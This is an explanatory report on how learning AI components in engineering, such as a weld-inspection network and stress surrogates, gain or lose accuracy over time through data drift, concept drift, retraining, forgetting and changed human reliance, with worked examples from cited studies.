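# Performance drift in learning AI components used in engineering: gains, losses and the checks needed over time

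## What is a learning component in engineering, and what about it can change after approval?

A learning component is a part of an engineering tool or system whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. Its developers collect examples of the task, and a computer program adjusts the numbers inside the component until its outputs match the examples closely enough to be useful. This process is called machine learning. In its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), the ship-classification society Bureau Veritas contrasts machine learning with software that follows fixed rules. Fixed-rule software suits jobs like checking a vessel's design against a list of requirements, but it works poorly on complicated patterns in data.

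Engineers use learning components to find flaws in welds, predict when a machine will need maintenance, stand in for slow simulations and steer equipment. Someone has to approve such a component before it goes into service, based on evidence of how well it worked at the time. Afterwards, it can get better or worse at its task, and this change over time is called performance drift, whatever the cause.

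### Three uses

Suppose an engineer wants the lightest steel bracket that will carry a given load. A finite-element simulation divides the bracket into thousands of small pieces and solves for the stress in each, which might take an hour per design. The engineer runs it on 500 designs and fits a model to the results. This surrogate model, as engineers call it, then estimates the peak stress for any new set of dimensions in well under a second. The engineer can still catch a wrong estimate by running the full simulation on the chosen bracket before anyone cuts metal. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, likewise identifies design and maintenance as stages where people may find it more feasible to verify an output before using it.

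Some learning components are inspection tools. For *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on X-ray images of welds. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", a UK regulatory principle for how far to reduce a risk.) A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers. This one sorts each image into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas pockets in the metal) and lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach the full depth of the joint). A human inspector may need minutes per image, while the network works in close to real time.

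In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller works out a correction, an actuator applies it, and the cycle repeats. One of Adelard's examples is a component that controls the flow rate through a pipe. Nobody reviews its output before the valve moves. Adelard also warns that such a component can be oversensitive to noise in its inputs, so its output may oscillate when the underlying signal is constant. The National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), add that controllers trained by trial and error can be highly effective on complex machinery but can also become unstable and cause crashes. Aviation already uses something similar. According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the latest standards for collision avoidance between aircraft use weighted risk models from machine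 learning in place of logic that designers had worked out scenario by scenario. The output of these collision avoidance systems, however, normally goes to a pilot, who flies the manoeuvre.

### Training, labels and the test set

Training is the fitting step. For the weld network it needs a large pile of radiographs and, for each one, a label: the confirmed right answer, which comes from inspection, measurement or later events. Labels are often the expensive part. The European nuclear industry's inspection network gives guidance on this in ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), where the labelled data come from sample pieces with known flaws, along with the position, type and orientation of each flaw. (The practice is still current: ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) lists it.)

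A model can do very well on the examples it trained on and badly on anything else, which engineers call overfitting. So developers measure performance on a test set, a collection of labelled cases that played no part in training. In this report, "test set" means the cases used for the final assessment, which ENIQ calls the "qualification dataset". ENIQ uses "test dataset" for the cases that developers consult during training. The weld network's test set contained 246 radiographs, with the following results.

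| True state of the weld | Test images | Classified correctly | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 passed as sound |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | none |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 passed as sound, 1 taken for lack of penetration |
| No anomaly | 77 | 72 | 4 taken for porosity, 1 taken for cracking |

The data in a test set comes from a particular time and place. If developers split one collection of images into a training set and a test set, both will share any gap in the collection, so the test will not reveal it. Adelard makes this point about test data in general, and it matters more as the collection ages.

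### Frozen, retrained, learning in service

Some components are frozen and never change after release. Retrained components also stay fixed in service, but their developers train them again offline from time to time and release the result. A third kind keeps learning in service, so it changes while people are using it. The FAA calls the first two kinds "learned" and the third "learning".

Retraining produces a new version, the candidate, which might replace the version in use, the incumbent. The acceptance test is the comparison used to decide whether the candidate may take over. The FAA holds that each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often a developer can update.

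Learning in service is attractive where conditions shift slowly, because the component can adapt to them, but nobody can test a version that does not exist yet. Adelard considers it probably infeasible in most cases to demonstrate that every possible change of behaviour is safe, and the FAA treats the matter as a research topic. ENIQ also leaves it out of scope, but outlines a way to get some of the benefit. A frozen model, M1, does the inspections, while a second model, M2, continues training on the data they produce. Inspectors may not use M2's results until M2 has been qualified as the next revision, so the process is in effect ordinary retraining.

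### Four things that can change

Take a fabrication yard that approves the weld network in January and freezes it.

In March the yard hires a new welding contractor, whose welds have more porosity. The network does worst on porosity (37 of 45 correct), so its overall accuracy can fall even though the network has not changed. This is data drift, a change in the inputs a component receives. The correct answer for the same input can also change. Engineers accept or reject porosity according to its dimensions, so if the client tightens the limit, a radiograph that showed an acceptable weld last month may show a reject today. For a component that sorts welds into accept and reject, this is concept drift.

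In June the X-ray detector begins to age and its images come out slightly paler, or someone updates the software that compresses the images before they reach the network. The network now receives different numbers, although neither it nor the welds have changed. This is also data drift (Adelard lists sensor degradation among the causes), but the remedy is different. A technician can recalibrate the detector or undo the software setting, while retraining the network on bad images might only hide the fault.

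In September the developers change the model itself by retraining the network with a few hundred new radiographs, and they release the result as version 2. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effects of such a change. In its view, they can appear on inputs with no apparent connection to what the developers altered, and even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result. Version 2 may therefore do better on average and still fail on welds that the previous version classified correctly, sometimes because training on new data has erased something the network had learned earlier.

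The last thing that can change is how people use the output. ENIQ describes four arrangements: the model can screen the data separately as a check on a human's own analysis, alert a human who still examines everything, select the areas that the human examines, or work alone. A yard can move from alerts to selection without deciding to. Inspectors who have seen a year of good alerts start to skim the areas the network leaves unmarked, and the result for those areas then depends on the network alone. Adelard describes a version of this in which users keep trusting a system because of its past record after drift has made it less reliable.

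Only the September change produced a new version. The file on the yard's computer stayed the same in March, in June and while the inspectors' habits slowly changed, so a procedure that requires a new review whenever the version number changes would have triggered only one review for the four changes.

### Why ordinary software approval fits badly

Approval of ordinary software depends on the assumption that it will keep behaving as it did in its tests until somebody edits the code. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, the UK's professional body for electrical engineers, explains that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proof that a system operates deterministically, and safely across all its functions. After an edit, engineers trace which parts of the code it affects and repeat the tests for those parts.

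A frozen learning component meets the assumption as far as its code is concerned, and ENIQ accepts that developers can then treat it like any other software package. But fixed code is not enough to assure its performance, because the evidence for that is of a different kind. Designers of conventional software aim for a correct answer at every input the specification allows, so it makes little difference which of those inputs turn up most often. The evidence for a learning component is an error rate over a sample, and Adelard points out that such a claim depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on their limits. If the mix of inputs changes, the error rate in the approval file no longer applies, even though each radiograph would still get the same output as in the test.

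The difference between learning components and conventional systems is partly one of degree. Conventional systems also fail in conditions their designers never considered, and the FAA expects to deal with a changed environment through the same in-service safety programme it applies to traditional designs.

Learning components differ even more from conventional ones when they are edited. In a conventional design, an engineer can derive each detailed requirement from a broader one and show the connection. The FAA gives the counterexample of a large neural network with thousands of weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), none of which an engineer can trace to a requirement. Without that connection, engineers have no sound way to identify the tests that an update leaves unaffected, and Adelard concludes that any change to what goes into training is likely to require complete revalidation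 of the model.

Checks therefore have to continue after approval. A monitor is a check that runs in service and raises an alarm when inputs, outputs or errors leave agreed limits. It needs a fallback, which is a simpler, verified method or a safe state that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. For the weld network, the fallback could simply be sending every radiograph to a human inspector.

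### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

If the agreed limits cover only overall accuracy, they can miss a large drop in a small slice, which is a defined subset of cases such as one material or one rare fault. The weld network got 231 of its 246 test images right (93.9%), but it scored 100% on lack of penetration and 82% on porosity. Small slices are also hard to measure. The network passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound, and with so few cracks in the test, that result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.4% and 11% (a 95% interval).

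The errors also differ widely in cost. Di Francesco and colleagues assign illustrative costs to each outcome. Repairing porosity costs £500, so the network wastes £500 when it reports porosity in a sound weld. Under their assumptions, an unrepaired crack leads to a failure that costs about £49,000 on average, nearly a hundred times as much, and the network's 15 errors cost roughly £170,000 in total. A different network that made 15 errors on the same images, all of them false alarms for porosity, would have the same accuracy of 93.9%, but its errors would cost £7,500.

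Their numbers also show how a component can stop being worth using while its accuracy stands still. They compare inspection by people alone with a hybrid arrangement, in which the network screens every weld and a person re-examines those it marks as cracked or lacking penetration. Suppose 90% of welds are sound and the defects divide evenly among the three types. The hybrid then costs about £391 per radiograph, counting repairs and failures, against £500 for people alone. If the share of sound welds falls to 80%, the hybrid costs about £738 and people alone £650, so the better choice has flipped. Over the same shift the network's expected accuracy goes from 93.5% to 93.4%. (The comparison assumes an inspector who never makes a mistake, which Di Francesco and colleagues themselves call unrealistic; with real inspectors the crossover would fall somewhere else.)

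The harm an error can do also depends on the component's surroundings. Criticality means how severe the consequences of a wrong output can be, given what else would catch it, and it is the usual basis for deciding how much checking a component needs. A surrogate model that underestimates the stress in a bracket has low criticality if the engineer always runs the full simulation before release, but much higher criticality if the yard drops that step to save time. The weld network's two missed cracks matter far less while a person still examines every radiograph. When the inspectors begin to skim, the network's criticality rises even if its error rates stay the same.

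## Why does accuracy fall when the component has not been changed?

The error rate of a frozen component can move only if the cases it meets have changed. Statisticians describe those cases by the probability of meeting an input x whose right answer is y, and they write it as a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input turns up, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be the right one when it does. Data drift changes P(x), and concept drift changes P(y|x). (Usage varies. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), for instance, applies "concept drift" to both and then separates "virtual" from "real" drift.)

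### What each kind of drift does to the error

Let L(x) be the component's average error on input x, with a subscript 0 for the period of approval and 1 for a later period. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in expected error into two parts that add up exactly:

data-drift part = Σ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] · L₀(x)

concept-drift part = Σ P₁(x) · [L₁(x) − L₀(x)]

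The data-drift part is the change in average error caused by the new mix of inputs, with the error on each input held at its old value. The concept-drift part is the change caused by the new error on each input, calculated over the new mix. Either part can be zero or negative.

Suppose a neural network sorts radiographs of welds into accept and reject, and misclassifies 4% of welds in thin plate and 12% in thick plate (these figures are invented).

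| Situation | Share of thin plate | Error, thin | Error, thick | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 50% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| More thick plate | 25% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| More thin plate | 75% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| More thick plate, tighter porosity limit | 25% | 6% | 14% | 12% |
| More thin plate, tighter porosity limit | 75% | 6% | 14% | 8% |

When the yard takes on more thick plate, the error rises to 10%, even though the network is as accurate on each thickness as before. If the yard takes on more thin plate instead, the error falls to 6%, so data drift has made the component more accurate. If the yard starts buying from another mill, with the same thicknesses and equally clear radiographs, the inputs may change a lot while the error stays the same.

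The client then tightens the porosity limit, and the network misjudges a further 2% of welds of each thickness. In a yard with more thick plate, the error is now 12%, up 4 points since approval, with 2 points from the change in mix and 2 from the new limit. In a yard with more thin plate, the error is 8%, the same as at approval, even though the network now does worse on both thicknesses. Concept drift can also improve accuracy. If the network had tended to reject welds with borderline pores, a tighter limit would make some of its false alarms correct.

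The formula breaks down when the inputs are new. Suppose the yard wins an order in 60 mm plate and has never radiographed any. There is no old error rate for 60 mm plate, so nobody can say how much of the loss comes from a change in the right answers. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare P(y|x) only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. That leaves them with three sources of loss, and each has its own repair. If there are more of the familiar but difficult cases, developers can refit the model with extra weight on the old examples of them. If the right answers have changed, they need new labels or an additional input. If the cases were rare or absent in training, they need to go and collect some. (Cai and colleagues concede that the line between difficult and unfamiliar cases is partly arbitrary.)

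An additional input can change the kind of drift an engineer sees. For example, a gearbox monitor may receive only a vibration level. A healthy gearbox vibrates more as its gears wear in normal use, so a reading that indicated a fault in its first year may be normal in its fifth, which is concept drift. If the monitor also receives the gearbox's age, the relation between age, vibration and faults may stay the same while only the ages change, which is data drift. Engineers would usually prefer data drift because they can detect it without waiting for labels. However, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which concept drift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real datasets.

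### Sensors, seasons and operating points

Sensors often degrade without failing. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini (2026), in *Meets Expectations*, give the example of an automated vehicle with a scratched camera lens. The vehicle detects fewer pedestrians and detects them later, but no part of it stops working. If the weather improves as the scratches appear, the easier images can hide the loss. A better sensor can also cause drift. A medical review, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), lists more accurate measurement technology among the causes. The same reasoning applies in engineering, because developers fit a component to readings that include the old instrument's blur and offsets, and a sharper instrument removes them.

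New materials and suppliers change the mix of cases, as the contractor with porous welds did, and they can also change the signal that the same flaw produces. For example, coarse-grained steel scatters ultrasound, so a crack in it returns a weaker echo.

For the surrogate model that estimates stress in brackets, the correct answer is the full simulation's result. P(y|x) therefore stays fixed unless someone changes the simulation software or its settings. The risk is almost entirely data drift, as designers move away from the 500 designs used to fit the model. Automatic optimisation makes this worse because it searches for light brackets with low predicted stress, and some of the designs it finds will look good only because the surrogate underestimates their stress.

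KW51, a 115-metre steel railway bridge near Leuven in Belgium, is a well-documented example of the effects of season and temperature. Engineers monitor a bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates when disturbed, because damage that reduces stiffness lowers them. Weather also affects them. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers tracked 14 of KW51's natural frequencies from October 2018 to January 2020, along with hourly steel temperature and humidity. *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024) shows one of these frequencies falling as the temperature rises, so the effect of a warm day can look a little like damage.

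Subtracting the average effect of temperature is not enough, because *Confidence Intervals for Conditional Covariances of Natural Frequencies* (2025) found that the correlations between the frequencies also depend on temperature. They are highest below 0°C, and the paper's 95% intervals for readings near 0°C and near 10°C do not overlap. A monitor built on one fixed pattern of correlation will therefore flag a healthy bridge as abnormal in a cold spell, and standard correction methods did produce many false alarms in cold periods. *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) adjusts both the expected frequencies and their correlations to the current temperature and humidity, which removed most of the problem. One of the method's five versions still gave a small cluster of false alarms around the end of January 2019. Missing temperature and humidity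 readings had left only four months of training data, too little to cover a full year of weather.

Correcting for weather, even perfectly, does not account for other changes to a bridge. In May 2021 a maintenance crew replaced rails on the KW51 bridge, after first storing the new ones on the sleepers. The stored rails added about 120 kg per metre, or nearly 14 tonnes if they ran the length of the bridge. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) notes that this may have affected the bridge's dynamic behaviour. Extra mass and lost stiffness both lower natural frequencies, so a monitor with no input for stored rails cannot distinguish between them.

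Process plants also move between operating points. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) compares January and April data from an air preheater, which uses exhaust heat to warm the air for combustion. The paper measures drift with the population stability index. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 is a large shift. The pressure difference in the flue gas scored 1.89, and the inlet temperature of the primary air scored 23.15. Correlations between the operating variables had also changed, and the paper counts this as concept drift, which seems hasty. A changed correlation between two inputs is a change in P(x), and it points to concept drift only if one of the two is the quantity the model predicts. The scores also do not measure any loss in accuracy, since inputs can shift a long way without affecting it.

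*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tests a detector of abnormal behaviour on several years of data from a testbed. The detector was trained on data from 2015 and performed sharply worse on later years. The researchers tried to recalibrate it by keeping the model and resetting its alarm threshold with data from 2017, but this was ineffective, and retraining remained the most reliable repair. They take this as indirect evidence that the testbed's configuration had changed, and with it the meaning of the readings. However, unfamiliar inputs could produce the same result, because no threshold can separate normal from abnormal readings once their scores are similar, so the cause of the decline is less certain than the decline itself.

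### The 91% figure

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that frozen models got worse in 91% of the cases they examined. They paired 4 standard types of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with 32 datasets, for a total of 128 pairs. Fifteen of the datasets concerned flight delays at US airports, 11 the next day's closing price of a stock, 4 patient delays at hospital clinics, and 2 the weather in Basel.

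The researchers simulated the deployments on past data. They picked a random date, trained a model on data from the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They repeated this 20,000 times. For each run they divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 means no change. They kept only pairs where the model fitted well at the start, and only datasets without abrupt jumps.

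They then plotted the ratio against the model's age and classified the patterns. For some models, the ratio barely changed over several years. Others got worse gradually, or worked well for a year and then failed quickly. Sometimes the median error held steady while the spread of errors grew. In some pairs, the error rose and fell on a 365-day cycle. This cycle was stronger, with higher peaks, for a neural network trained on three months of weather data than for the same network trained on a full year.

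Vela and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for what they counted as degradation in the 91% figure. Elsewhere in the paper they call a model accurate as long as its squared error stays below twice the starting value, but they apply that limit to only two sample datasets.

The 91% is not a failure rate for engineering tools, because none of the data came from an inspection, a machine or a simulation. Of the 32 datasets, 26 were about flights and stocks, and fifteen airports in one country are hardly independent tests. Also, if a stock price doubles and the model's percentage errors stay the same, its squared error in dollars quadruples, which would look like severe ageing.

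There is also no comparison with a fresh model, and a later period may be harder for any model to predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a clinical study, accounts for this by comparing the old model with one trained on data from the target year. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the fresh model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.74, ageing has removed 0.06 of the 0.30 by which the fresh model beats guessing, or 20%.

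Vela and colleagues also claim that drift in the data cannot by itself explain the degradation. Taken literally, this conflicts with the decomposition, because the expected error of a frozen model cannot change unless P(x) or P(y|x) changes. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that degradation depends on the choice of model as well as on the drift. On one dataset, with the same training and test periods, the neural network began to fail after a year while the linear regression stayed accurate.

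Later work found more mixed results. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image classifiers on Yearbook, a collection of dated school portraits. One model with an early training cutoff fell from 91.0% accuracy to 70.7% on later pictures, while another with a later cutoff rose from 85.9% to 91.4%. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which is closer to engineering, followed forecasts of processor and memory load across 16 series. Error was roughly constant in most series and two machines had sudden drops in performance, with no general pattern of gradual decline. Retraining on a fixed calendar would waste effort on the stable series and could easily come too late for the sudden drops.

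### Failures that maintenance prevents

Some components, when they work well, change the cases they later receive. If a model predicts that a pump bearing will fail within three weeks and the crew replaces it before it fails, the maintenance record cannot show whether the warning was right. *Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms* (Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar, 2026) describes the same difficulty with an industrial membrane. Nobody can confirm a forecast that the membrane will need replacing in eighteen months until it wears out, and preventive maintenance may keep that from happening.

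When developers retrain a model on a record with missing failures, the model becomes biased, and the direction of the bias depends on how they treat those failures. Suppose a plant installs 100 pumps and replaces any still running after three years. Twenty pumps fail before then, at an average age of two years. Developers who use only the failures will conclude that a pump lasts two years on average, although 80 of them lasted at least three. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (Ganesaraman and Kulkarni, 2026) handles such records with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that would count each replaced pump in this example as having lasted at least three years. But the method assumes that removal is unrelated to a part's condition, which is true when parts are replaced on a fixed schedule but not when a model chooses them, because crews then remove the ones that look worst.

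Early removal also discards the most informative data. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates this loss for bearing-like wear, where damage grows with roughly the cube of age and most of the signal comes near the end. If developers see only the first half of each bearing's life, they keep about 3% of the information (0.5⁵) and need 32 times as many bearings to make up for it. The result is theoretical and depends heavily on the shape of the wear curve. For an exponential curve, the first 60% of life keeps 96% of the information.

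The more dangerous mistake is to record the rescued bearings as healthy. The new training data then contain many bearings that vibrated strongly and did not fail, so the retrained model will rate strong vibration as fairly safe. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this feedback loop for healthcare in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. The original model estimates the risk if nobody acts, whereas its replacement estimates the risk when people act on the original's warnings, so its estimates become wrong once those warnings stop.

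Suppose a worn bearing has a 40% chance of failing if nobody touches it, and crews replace any bearing with a predicted risk above 20%, which cuts the chance to 2%. The original model predicts 40%, so the crews replace such bearings and 2% fail. The retrained model predicts 2%, so the crews leave them alone and 40% fail. The next version predicts 40% again. Liley and colleagues prove that predictions oscillate endlessly between two values in this way if the response to the predicted risk is steep enough. With a gentler response, the predictions converge, but not to the risk of leaving the bearing alone. For example, if maintenance effort rises with the predicted risk so that the actual risk is 40% × (1 − predicted risk), successive versions predict 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and converge on about 29%. That figure includes the effect of the maintenance the model prompts, so anyone who reads it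 as the risk of leaving the bearing alone will underestimate that risk.

The proof assumes that each version trains only on the latest round of data, so a plant that keeps its older failure records should see a weaker effect. Liley and colleagues discuss one remedy, a hold-out set of cases where nobody acts on the score. This is easy to arrange for cheap cooling fans, but not for a bearing whose failure could injure someone. A workshop can still cut open the old bearing after it is replaced and measure how worn it was.

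## Why can an update raise average accuracy and still lose cases the old version got right?

In an invented example, a fabrication yard compares a candidate weld network with the incumbent on 10,000 radiographs, 200 of cracked welds and 9,800 of sound ones. The incumbent finds 180 of the cracks and falsely flags 490 sound welds, which makes it 94.9% accurate. The candidate finds 176 cracks and falsely flags 196 sound welds, which makes it 97.8% accurate. The candidate is therefore 2.9 percentage points more accurate, but it misses 24 cracks where the incumbent missed 20.

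The yard learns more by comparing the two versions image by image. An image that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip.

| True state of the weld | Both right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked (200) | 166 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Sound (9,800) | 9,240 | 70 | 364 | 126 |

The candidate misses 14 cracks that the incumbent found and finds 10 that the incumbent missed. With so few flips, the difference could be due to chance, which the acceptance test would need to check. An overall flip rate would also hide the lost cracks. The 84 negative flips are only 0.84% of the images, and the candidate keeps 99.1% of the incumbent's right answers, but it still finds only 92.2% of the cracks the incumbent found.

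The yard gets 294 fewer false alarms but misses four more cracks. It loses money overall if a missed crack costs more than about 74 times as much as a false alarm. Di Francesco and colleagues used illustrative costs for their weld network of £49,000 for a missed crack and £500 for a needless repair. At those costs, the yard would save £147,000 on repairs and lose £196,000 to failures.

### An average that ignores consequence

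Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, which is the average error over all N training examples:

loss = (1/N) · Σ error(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Unless developers weight the errors differently, a missed crack counts no more in training than an equally confident false alarm. If 2% of the training images show cracks, as in the yard's test, a small drop in the average error on sound welds can outweigh a rise almost 49 times as large on cracked ones. Developers can give cracks more weight, but this usually brings back some of the false alarms.

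The incumbent does not appear in the formula. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that minimising the average does not constrain what a model does with any specific sample. A candidate that finds all 180 cracks the incumbent found can have the same loss as one that misses 14 of them and finds 14 others. The paper adds that an update can lose robustness in the same way, because the candidate may misclassify a tampered image that the incumbent classified correctly.

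### A changed mix of training cases

Retraining usually adds data, and the new data rarely contain the same mix of cases as the old. This can change a classifier's estimate of the chance of a crack, because that estimate depends on how common cracks were in its training set.

Suppose a faint line appears 30 times as often in radiographs of cracked welds as in radiographs of sound ones. If 1 training image in 20 shows a crack, a weld with this line has a 61% chance of being cracked, and the network reports a crack. The developers then add thousands of images from routine production, nearly all showing sound welds, and the share of images with cracks drops to 1 in 50. The same line now implies a 38% chance, so the network passes the weld.

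This kind of shift removes false alarms and loses borderline cracks, which is the overall pattern in the yard's example. It can't be the only change there, because it would not make the new network find 10 cracks that the old version missed or raise 70 new false alarms. Where it is the only change, developers can undo it without retraining by lowering the probability at which the network reports a crack.

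### Shared weights and forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill caused by training on new data. It happens because a network uses the same weights to produce answers for many different inputs, so adjusting them for one input changes the answers for others.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it estimates the stress in a bracket as w₁ × load + w₂ × heating, in arbitrary units. The developers first train it on a loaded, heated bracket (load 1, heating 1) whose true stress is 2, which sets both weights to 1. They then train it on a cold bracket (load 1, heating 0) whose true stress is also 2. The model's estimate is 1, so training raises w₁ to 2. The other weight, w₂, stays at 1 because it has no effect when heating is 0. The model now gives 3 for the heated bracket, which it used to get right.

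Weights of 2 and 0 would have given the correct answer for both brackets, so the model had enough capacity to fit both. It lost the old answer only because the new training data contained no heated bracket.

Samuel and Ahmed (2025), in *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems*, measured forgetting in surrogate models that predict drag from the shapes of ship hulls, cars and gliders. Continual learning means training a model on data that arrive in stages, so they split each dataset into batches and trained one model on the batches in turn. In seven of the nine benchmarks, each batch covered a different range of drag, and in the other two, each batch contained a different style of car body.

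One benchmark used 10,000 ship hulls, each described by 44 design parameters. A model trained only on each new batch had an average final error of 0.53 on the newest hulls (in thousandths of the drag coefficient), compared with 0.71 for a model trained on all the data together. On the oldest hulls, its error was 4.07, nearly seven times the other model's 0.59. By these figures, the model trained batch by batch would have a lower average error overall only if more than about 92% of the test hulls came from the newest range. This could easily happen if developers test an update on the data that prompted it, and they could then miss the loss on older hulls.

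Sorting designs by drag is an extreme way to divide them, since real projects seldom move through ranges that do not overlap. Forgetting was milder when the cars were divided by body style. With cars described as clouds of surface points, training on each new body style alone gave an overall error of 6.0%, compared with 3.3% for training on everything. When the same cars arrived in order of drag, the errors were 13.2% and 3.4%. Later data can also improve predictions for earlier cases. On the 800 gliders, all three methods designed to limit forgetting had a lower error on the first batch at the end of training than just after learning it, perhaps because one batch was too little to learn from.

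### Forgetting in models of materials

Materials scientists use a surrogate called an interatomic potential to estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, instead of running a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Developers train a general model on a large database of crystals. Users then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a small set of examples of the material they care about.

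*An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a general model fine-tuned on 900 atomic arrangements of one battery electrolyte, a compound of lithium, phosphorus, sulfur and chlorine. Plain fine-tuning improved the model's accuracy for lithium, phosphorus and chlorine but made it much worse for elements outside the electrolyte, such as arsenic and tin, and even for sulfur. Yet the fine-tuned model predicted the movement of lithium through related materials better than the general model had, so an engineer who tested only that property would have approved it. In lithium nitride, it wrongly predicted that nitrogen atoms would drift through the crystal, which did not happen in the reference calculation.

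Newer results are more encouraging. In *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models*, Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a stronger general model on 500 arrangements of the same electrolyte. Every method they tried, including plain fine-tuning, improved the model's accuracy on closely related compounds. They suspect that weak general models and poor training set-ups contributed a lot to the earlier failures.

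But better models did not get rid of forgetting. When Tompa and colleagues fine-tuned a model of inorganic crystals on about 20,000 arrangements of organic molecules, plain fine-tuning gave the best accuracy of any method on the new molecules, but its errors on the original crystals grew by orders of magnitude. They also searched for "holes", where a model predicts that atoms squeezed close together attract each other when they should repel. In models fine-tuned without replaying any old data, the number of holes grew with the amount of training data, even as accuracy on the target material improved. Standard test data do not reveal the holes because the data contain no atoms squeezed that close together. The holes caused no visible trouble in simulations at moderate temperatures, so they may not matter to someone who only runs those, but they would matter a lot in a search for unusual structures.

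### Luck in the training run

Even retraining from scratch on the same data changes which cases a network gets right. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs can produce networks that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gave an early measurement of these losses in image recognition. It compared two copies of a network that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those disagreements are losses, replacing one copy with the other causes negative flips (images the old copy got right and the new one gets wrong) on 5.2% of the test images, with no gain in accuracy. A smaller network, trained twice, had 6.4% negative flips.

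Replacing this smaller network with a larger one cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but 4.9% of the images were still negative flips, which the old network classified correctly and the new one did not. About 9.3% were positive flips, so the update lost roughly one image for every two it gained. The networks tended to be uncertain about the images that flipped, but uncertainty did not separate these images cleanly from the rest, so developers could not find all the losses by reviewing only the uncertain cases. Similarly, retraining the weld network may change which cracks it misses even if the total stays at 20.

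The choice of training data also causes instability, even in models where the starting weights make no difference. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) retrained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on diabetes records that arrived in six batches. Performance fluctuated most when they used only the latest batch. A random sample of about the same size, drawn from all past batches, did about as well as the full history, so the fluctuation probably came from the latest batch's narrow range of data rather than its size.

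### Wrong labels in the new data

Retraining also teaches a network any mistakes in the new labels. Suppose an inspector at a new contractor mistakes hairline cracks for scratches on the detector and labels those welds as sound. The retrained network will learn to pass hairline cracks. If the same inspector labels the test images, each hairline crack that the incumbent finds will count as a false alarm, and each one that only the candidate passes will count as a positive flip. The yard will then record the loss in crack detection as an improvement. Maintenance records that list rescued bearings as healthy cause similar errors.

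Labels can also be correct but inconsistent with the old ones. Two quantum-mechanical programs may give similar forces between atoms but measure energy from different zero points, so users who fine-tune a model on results from another program have to estimate the offset for each element. Tompa and colleagues found that a crude estimate, based on averages, made force errors two to three times as large as a careful one did, a bigger difference than any they saw between fine-tuning methods. Some models of ice fine-tuned with the crude estimate had low validation errors but failed in simulation, often within 50 picoseconds.

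### When people have learned what to trust

A negative flip does more harm if people have stopped checking that kind of case. For example, an inspector might reasonably stop looking for lack of penetration once the weld network has a perfect record of detecting it. If the updated network then misses a few cases, nobody will catch them.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers sorted boxes into defective and sound with advice from a computer. The software assigned defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot them, but they could learn when the advice was wrong (for example, on every blue square). Accepting the advice earned workers 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing.

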